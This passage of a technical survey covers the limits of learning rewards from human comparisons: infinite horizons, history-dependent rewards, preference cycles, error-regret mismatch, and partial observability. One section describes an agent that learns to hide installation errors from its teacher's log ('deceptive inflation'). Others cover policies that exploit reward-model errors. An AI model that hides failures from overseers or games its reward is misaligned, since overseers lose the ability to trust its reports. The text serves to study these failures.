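The proof works backwards from the last step. Because there are finitely many actions, at least one action after each history leads to a top-ranked lottery. One step earlier, each action leads to a random mixture of continuations. By consistency, a mixture of the best continuations is at least as good as a mixture of any others with the same probabilities.

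The proof doesn't rely on continuity or on a reward, so it covers the teacher who puts safety first and one who uses a second criterion only to break ties in the first. These teachers have a preferred policy even though no reward expresses their ranking, so the failure lies in the reward model rather than in their preferences.

### Always later, but not never

With an infinite horizon, even a perfectly clear ranking of trajectories may have no best trajectory. For example, if a teacher wants a parcel delivered as late as possible but ranks non-delivery last, every delivery time is worse than a later one.

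No discounted return with bounded rewards matches this ranking. Let $G_n$ be the return from collecting the prize at step $n$, and $G_\infty$ the return from never collecting it. The trajectory that collects the prize at step $n$ is identical to the one that never collects it until that step, so, with discounting, $G_n$ approaches $G_\infty$ as $n$ grows. If each delay raises the return, $G_\infty$ must be higher than every $G_n$. Never collecting the prize would then rank first instead of last.

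The conflict could easily go undetected if the learner's training data contain only comparisons between different collection times. A reward of −1 for the prize and 0 for everything else fits all of these comparisons, because $-\gamma^n$ rises with each delay. An agent that maximises this reward never collects the prize, which is the worst outcome for the teacher.

Rewards that grow without limit can reproduce the ranking. If collecting the prize at step $n$ gives a reward of $\frac{n}{n+1}\gamma^{-n}$, the discounted returns for collecting it at steps 1, 2, 3 and so on are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and never collecting it has a return of 0. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward at step 100 would be about 37,000. But there is no optimal policy, because collecting the prize one step later always gives a higher return.

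Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) describe a similar case in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven in return for one day in Hell. He accepts, and at the end of each day in Hell, God offers him the same deal again. Accepting always looks better than refusing, so he spends eternity in Hell. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that being able to make binding commitments can save a rational agent from such losses. The robot could commit itself to collecting the prize at step 1,000, which beats never collecting it, but the ranking gives no reason to stop there rather than at step 1,001.

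The argument about limits also shows that no discounted reward can rank as a more ordinary teacher does, one who doesn't care when the robot collects the prize as long as it eventually does. All the $G_n$ would then be equal, and $G_\infty$ would equal them too. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) therefore translates goals such as reaching a place eventually, or staying safe for ever, into long-run average reward. If every step after the prize earns 1 and every earlier step earns 0, the average is 1 whenever the robot collects the prize and 0 if it never does.

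### Giving the reward a memory

The obvious remedy for the variety teacher is a reward that depends on the past. The robot would receive 1 whenever its action differs from the previous one, and 0 otherwise. The reward is then 1 for LR and RL and 0 for LL and RR, and the robot alternates for ever. If the state includes the last action, this reward is Markov, so theorems about Markov rewards apply to the enlarged environment.

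This remedy works for any teacher who satisfies the four conditions of expected utility theory on finite histories. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a transition $t$ after a history $h$ as the change in utility,

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. But the agent may have to remember everything that has happened. With two actions, there are more than 33 million histories of 25 steps. Abel and colleagues doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of histories grows so quickly. The teacher would also have to provide enough comparisons to determine a reward for each history.

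Giving the reward memory doesn't let it match every teacher's ranking either. Bowling and colleagues consider a teacher who penalises variance. The environment first pays 0 or 1 at random, and the agent then chooses a payment of 0 or 1. If the penalty is more than twice the variance, the best policy is to choose the amount the agent didn't get first, so that the total is always 1. An agent that remembers the first payment can follow this policy, and a reward can make the policy optimal. But a penalty on variance also violates independence, so even a reward with unlimited memory can't reproduce this teacher's ranking of all lotteries.

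An agent has far fewer states to handle if it remembers only the relevant parts of its history. A *reward machine* is a small set of internal states that track progress, such as "has the key" and "has opened the door", with rules for moving between them and a reward for each move. The agent's policy then depends on the pair of environment state and machine state (*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). A grid of 100 squares with a five-state machine has only 500 such pairs.

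Someone still has to design the reward machine. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, call this a potentially daunting task and show what data on an agent's states and policy would be enough to infer the machine. In *RLAF* (2025), a similar machine acts as the teacher, comparing trajectories by their progress through a task. The paper proves that the learned policy is close to optimal for a goal that depends on history, but one of its assumptions is that the reward model can express the goal, which is in doubt when the teacher is human.

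### Several teachers at once

A group of teachers can lack a matching reward even if each teacher has one. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example with two objectives, which could belong to two teachers. One gives each step of play a reward of 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5. The other gives each step of work a reward of 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. The two returns add up to 1.00 for playing for ever, 3.00 for working for ever, and 3.20 for playing once and then working for ever.

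The best plan is therefore to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the best plan will again be to play first, so an agent that recalculates every day plays for ever, which is the worst of the three options. Pitis proves that when discount factors may differ, no Markov reward can combine the objectives and satisfy a set of plausible axioms, including that the group's plans don't change merely because time passes.

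The remedy requires one extra number per objective. At each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor. After one day, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Starting work is then worth 2.70 and playing for another day first is worth 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan. One drawback is that the first day's preferences govern all later days, so Pitis also proposes letting their influence fade.

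Pooling raters' preferences can also produce cycles. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives the standard example, in which three raters rank the options a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. The group prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, each by two votes to one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the log odds around any cycle must add up to zero, because the differences in reward cancel. Here they add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a non-zero sum around a cycle rules out any single-number reward. The best fit in this example gives all three options the same reward, which hides the disagreement.

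A single program can behave like such a group. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), language models that make the same comparisons repeatedly can have cyclic preferences, which a mixture of several consistent rankings can explain.

Some recent methods keep a reward but capture more of the raters' preferences. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) constructs rewards that preserve every unanimous preference, even when majority preferences form a cycle, and that rank an option first if it beats every other option by majority. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) adds a separate term for cycles to the usual difference in rewards. Nash learning from human feedback, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reviews, drops the reward and looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the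 time. For the three raters, that policy chooses each option a third of the time.

How much this matters in practice depends on how often cycles occur. *TASTE* (2026) collected designers' judgements of AI-generated graphics on nine criteria. Cycles were no more common than random rankings would produce on any criterion, and were significantly rarer on four. The designers seem to have shared a weak common ranking, with individual noise, rather than split into factions with opposing tastes.

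## What a nearly correct ranking guarantees

Even when some reward can reproduce the teacher's ranking, a learned reward model will usually get part of that ranking wrong. Suppose a robot can choose between 10,000 routes through a deterministic warehouse, and the reward model ranks them exactly as the teacher does, except that it puts the teacher's worst route first. The model orders 99.98% of pairs correctly, with only 9,999 errors in about 50 million pairs, but an agent that maximises the learned return takes the worst route.

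Conversely, a model that puts the best route first and reverses the order of all the others has an accuracy of only 0.02%, but the agent still takes the best route.

The teacher may never see the misranked route. If the learner chose routes at random for 700 comparisons, the number in Christiano and colleagues' robotics experiments, there would be an 87% chance that none of them included it. But the agent searches for the highest learned return, which leads it to that route.

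### Low average error and high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) calls this problem an *error-regret mismatch*. The reward model has a low average error on its training distribution, but the policy optimal under the model has high regret. Regret here describes a whole policy instead of a segment. It is the policy's shortfall from the best expected return, divided by the difference between the best and worst expected returns, so it lies between 0 and 1.

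Let $D$ be the distribution of state–action pairs in the training data, $R$ the true reward and $\hat R$ the learned one. Fluri and colleagues call $D$ *safe*, for an error level $\varepsilon$ and a regret level $L$, if the condition

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat R(s,a) - R(s,a)|}{\text{range}\,R}\right] \le \varepsilon$$

guarantees that every optimal policy under $\hat R$ has regret below $L$. The range of $R$ is the highest true reward minus the lowest.

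If $D$ gives every state–action pair some probability, a small enough $\varepsilon$ makes it safe for any $L$ above 0. The reason is that an average error of $\varepsilon$ allows an error of at most $\varepsilon/D(s,a)$ on any one pair (as a fraction of the range), so the learned reward must be close to the true one everywhere. It is enough that

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{\text{range}\,J}{\text{range}\,R}\cdot \min_{(s,a)} D(s,a)\cdot L,$$

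where the range of $J$ is the difference between the best and worst policies' expected returns. This bound is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt 2$.

The condition is very strict, because it depends on the rarest pair. With 1,000 equally common pairs and $L = 0.1$, the average error must be below 0.007% of the range of rewards, even in the most favourable environment. With a million pairs, the error must be a thousand times smaller.

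For any fixed $\varepsilon$, some data distributions are unsafe. A distribution is unsafe whenever some policy has regret of at least $L$ and the pairs it visits make up less than $\varepsilon$ of the data, because a reward model can then give those pairs the highest reward and still be correct everywhere else.

Suppose the robot can drive to the depot, the shelf or the ditch, with true returns of 9, 1 and 0 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Steps into the ditch or inside it make up 0.1% of the training data. If the reward model gives each of these steps a reward of 1 instead of 0 and makes no other mistakes, its average error is 0.1% of the range. But the ditch now has a learned return of 10, so the robot drives into it and has a regret of 1, the worst possible.

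More data about the ditch would solve this problem, but there may be too many bad policies for the data to cover them all. Suppose at least $1/\varepsilon$ policies have regret of $L$ or more, and no two share a state–action pair. Their shares of the data can't add up to more than 1, so at least one policy has a share of $\varepsilon$ or less. Fluri and colleagues conclude that every data distribution is unsafe in that case. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. It could give a harmful answer in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some styles will be so rare in the data that misjudging them barely affects the training error.

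These are worst-case results, so a single bad reward model makes a distribution unsafe, even if no learning program would ever produce that model. Fluri and colleagues leave open how often such mismatches cause the failures people see in practice.

### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

Developers of language models usually limit the optimiser's search by penalising departures from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it was before this stage of training. For each prompt, training then maximises

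$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is 0 when the two policies are the same, and it grows as $\pi$ favours answers that are rare under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z},$$

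where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for $r(y)$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Reward gaps therefore matter even in a deterministic environment. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and $\beta = 1$, a gap of 1 makes the optimal policy give the better answer 73% of the time. A gap of 10 raises this to over 99.99%. Both gaps are consistent with the same ranking, so the exact proof for deterministic environments does not apply to penalised training.

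The penalty gives some protection against overrated answers. Suppose a terrible answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the reference policy, and all other answers have equal learned rewards. Without a penalty, the terrible answer becomes optimal if the reward model overrates it enough to rank it first. With $\beta = 1$, a learned reward 5 higher than the others raises its probability to only 1.5%, but one 10 higher raises it to 69%.

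Fluri and colleagues prove that, with the penalty, a small enough error guarantees that training reduces regret, provided the data cover everything and the reference policy isn't already optimal for the penalised true objective. But for a fixed error, training can produce a policy with high regret even with the penalty. This can happen, for example, when the teacher compares answers sampled from the reference policy, if every prompt has a bad answer that this policy gives rarely enough. Language models give most possible answers a tiny probability, so Fluri and colleagues expect real models to meet this condition.

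A stronger guarantee is possible if the reward model is accurate on every answer. *PoEM* (2026) shows that if no reward is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the KL divergence between the learned optimum and the true one is at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta^2)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, the bound is 0.005, so the probability of any set of answers changes by at most 5 percentage points. A small average error on the training data doesn't give this guarantee. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the effect of average error using a coefficient that grows as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data.

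This suggests labelling the outputs that training is likely to favour. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that gives a good answer most of the time and otherwise gives one of $K$ bad ones, which the reward model wrongly prefers. Labelling a bad answer corrects its reward. Suppose $K = 100$ and the bad answers are equally likely, with a total probability of 1%. If the penalty is weak enough for training to exploit the errors, then even after labelling 7,000 of the original model's outputs, there is at least a 95% chance that the trained policy gives bad answers more than 10% of the time, compared with 1% before training.

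Dandapanthula and colleagues instead sample from an "envelope" distribution, which gives more weight to answers that a trained policy might favour. In the same example, 1,536 labels are then enough to correct all 100 errors with 95% probability. In their experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, envelope samples also reduced exploitation of the reward model's errors, while samples from the original model did not. The theory assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the learned one, which they say one usually can't verify.

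### A perfect ranking that trains slowly

All of these results concern the optimal policy under a learned reward, but real training may stop long before reaching that policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training a language model can be slower with a reward model that ranks perfectly than with a much less accurate one.

Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable score for each answer, and a higher score makes that answer more likely. Without a penalty, policy-gradient training raises the score of answer $y$ at the rate

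$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}[r(y')]\big).$$

A policy may nearly always give one of two equally likely answers. If their rewards are 0.50 and 0.51, the better answer's score rises at a rate of only 0.0025, compared with 0.25 if the rewards are 0 and 1. The reward model could rank every answer correctly in both cases. If rewards must stay between −1 and 1, the model in the first case may have used most of that range to separate answers that the policy almost never gives.

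Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the *reward variance*, the variance of the learned reward over answers sampled from the current policy. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward, learned or true, by a fixed amount is at least of order $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start of training. Reducing $V$ by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the lower bound ten times as long. The proof shows that low variance makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly.

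A second theorem concerns policies with a separate score for each answer. For any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow. Another reward model gives one good answer a much higher reward than the rest, and its accuracy is at most $2/n$ for $n$ possible answers. It trains the same policy quickly, in time at most of order $1/p$, where $p$ is the good answer's starting probability.

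In their main experiment, the researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and took the true rewards from an existing reward model. They fitted five reward models to different mixtures of comparisons. These correctly ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs and had reward variances between 0.31 and 0.63. They made a sixth model by shrinking the differences between true rewards without changing their order. It had an accuracy of 100% and a reward variance of 0.11.

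The true reward rose much more slowly when training used the perfectly accurate model than when it used less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one learned model worked better than training on the true reward, which had a variance of 0.26. After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. Accuracy alone was therefore a poor guide to this increase, but averaging it with variance gave a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlation arose partly because the comparison included a model designed to be slow, and Razin and colleagues note that its sign can vary with the choice of reward models.

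Slow training is a different failure from a wrong optimum. Without a penalty, the compressed reward has the same optimal answers as the true one, so the remedy may be more training. If the reward model ranks a bad answer first, more training makes the result worse. In longer runs with learned rewards, the researchers found that the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. With a penalty, compression also changes the optimum, because shrinking every gap tenfold has the same effect as increasing $\beta$ tenfold.

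The distinction also explains why overrating a rare answer may do no harm for a while. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified class of policies, that if rewards are wrong only for answers whose probability is below some threshold, training for a limited time gives almost the same policy as training on the true reward. But that threshold shrinks exponentially with training time.

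Some errors in the reward model help training. If a policy often gives a mediocre answer, training can get stuck on it because better answers are too rare to have much influence on the gradient. Shang and colleagues prove that underrating the mediocre answer can then make the true reward rise faster.

### Accuracy as a predictor of trained models

A reward model's accuracy predicts performance much better when the model is used only to choose among existing answers than when it is used to train a policy. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (*RewardBench 2*, 2025) tested 113 reward models on a benchmark that mostly requires picking the correct answer out of four. They also had a language model write 16 answers to each question in seven other tests and kept the answer each reward model scored highest. The correlation between the benchmark score and performance on those tests was 0.87.

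Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy. They conclude that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results.

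Choosing among 16 answers optimises much less strongly than reinforcement learning does. An overrated answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears in only 0.16% of sets of 16, while reinforcement learning can make it more common over time. Compressing the rewards does no harm here either, because the answers stay in the same order.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two reward models that write out reasons before choosing an answer. Their accuracies on three benchmarks were almost the same: 74.1% and 74.7%, 87.9% and 88.5%, and 65.2% and 65.1%. The researchers used each to train the same language model. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but performance on other tests improved with the first reward model and collapsed with the second.

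The second model more often made the right choice for the wrong reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points. On one benchmark, this happened in 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the first model. A policy can exploit a preference for bullet points by adding them to bad answers.

Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues used for training, the correlation between accuracy and the trained policy's average performance was only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. For a score that also required the right reasons, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.96. These figures come from a small set of reward models, and a language model judged the reasons. The accuracies were also close together (about 73% to 76% on one benchmark), which tends to lower a correlation. Still, the collapse shows that two reward models with nearly equal accuracy can have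 very different effects.

Shang and colleagues gave more weight to ranking errors that are harmful according to their theory. The weighted measure usually predicted performance after training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with performance could still be weak.

### Teachers who see only part of what happened

A reward model may reproduce every choice a teacher makes and still be wrong because the teacher lacked information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* gives the example of a software assistant that can hide error messages from the log its teacher reads.

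In a version with invented numbers, a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error is worth −2, a hidden failure is worth −3, and not trying is worth 0. Half of all attempts succeed, so installing the software openly is worth 2 on average, and hiding any errors is worth 1.5. But if the log doesn't mention the installation, the teacher can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or didn't try. A teacher who considers these equally likely values such a log at −1.5, so hiding errors seems to be worth 2.25 on average. An agent trained on this teacher's comparisons learns to hide errors. If the teacher thought such a log had more than a 2/3 chance of being a hidden failure, the agent would install the software openly.

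With unlimited comparisons, standard training maximises the average return that the teacher believes the agent has achieved, $J_{\text{obs}}$, instead of the true expected return, $J$. The paper proves what can go wrong when the same events always produce the same observations. Suppose the trained policy maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not $J$, and a truly optimal policy maximises $J$ but not $J_{\text{obs}}$. Compared with the optimal policy, the trained one must then show at least one of two faults:

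- *Deceptive inflation*: the teacher overestimates its results more.
- *Overjustification*: the teacher underestimates its results less, but the policy gives up some true return.

The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The trained policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so this difference is larger for it. Its average overestimate must therefore be larger or its average underestimate smaller. An assistant overjustifies, for example, when it writes a long log that its teacher doesn't want to read, just to prove that it did the work.

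A learner that knew the teacher's beliefs could account for them. In four small simulations where standard training chose the wrong policy, a learner with this knowledge found the right one three times, once by luck. In the fourth, the policy it learned still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same to the teacher whether or not the assistant was suppressing error messages, so the learner can infer only an average of the rewards for the two cases, however many comparisons of this kind it gets.

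### Using the reward in a new environment

Errors in a learned reward can also be harmless until the environment changes. On the icy ramp, suppose the learned reward is 1 too low for the step to the depot and 4 too high for the slide into the ditch. The robot reaches the depot four times as often as the ditch, so the errors cancel in the expected return for going right. If the ice gets worse and the robot slides 95% of the time, going left has the higher true expected return, by 0.55. But the errors now add 3.75 to the learned return for going right, so the robot goes right and usually slides into the ditch.

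This mechanism underlies the theorem of Skalse and colleagues about actions whose effects change after training. It applies when the data depend only on the expected results of actions, as an optimal agent's demonstrations do. Rankings by regret have the same weakness. Comparisons of individual trajectories by return are safer, because the teacher sees the depot and the ditch separately. If the teacher's errors follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data are unlimited, these comparisons would reveal both mistakes in this example, but they can't determine the reward for transitions that never happen in training. If the reward depends only on the state and action, errors can't cancel between next states in this way.

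Teaching in several environments can fill some of these gaps. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves the weights ambiguous if trajectories in another can differ in ways that the first doesn't allow. For example, if every route through one warehouse crosses the same number of icy squares at the same times, comparing those routes can't reveal the penalty for ice. Comparing routes through a second warehouse, where the number varies, can reveal it.

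Their algorithm first selects environments that together reveal as much as possible about the weights, then selects questions within them. They tested it on two sets of 50 small deterministic environments, holding out 10 from each set for evaluation. In the simpler set, the learned rewards led to optimal policies in all the held-out environments, whether the feedback was comparisons, demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. The same number of randomly chosen questions left substantially higher regret. The algorithm needed four to seven environments on average, depending on the type of feedback. However, it chose them using the true reward, which a designer trying to learn the reward doesn't have.
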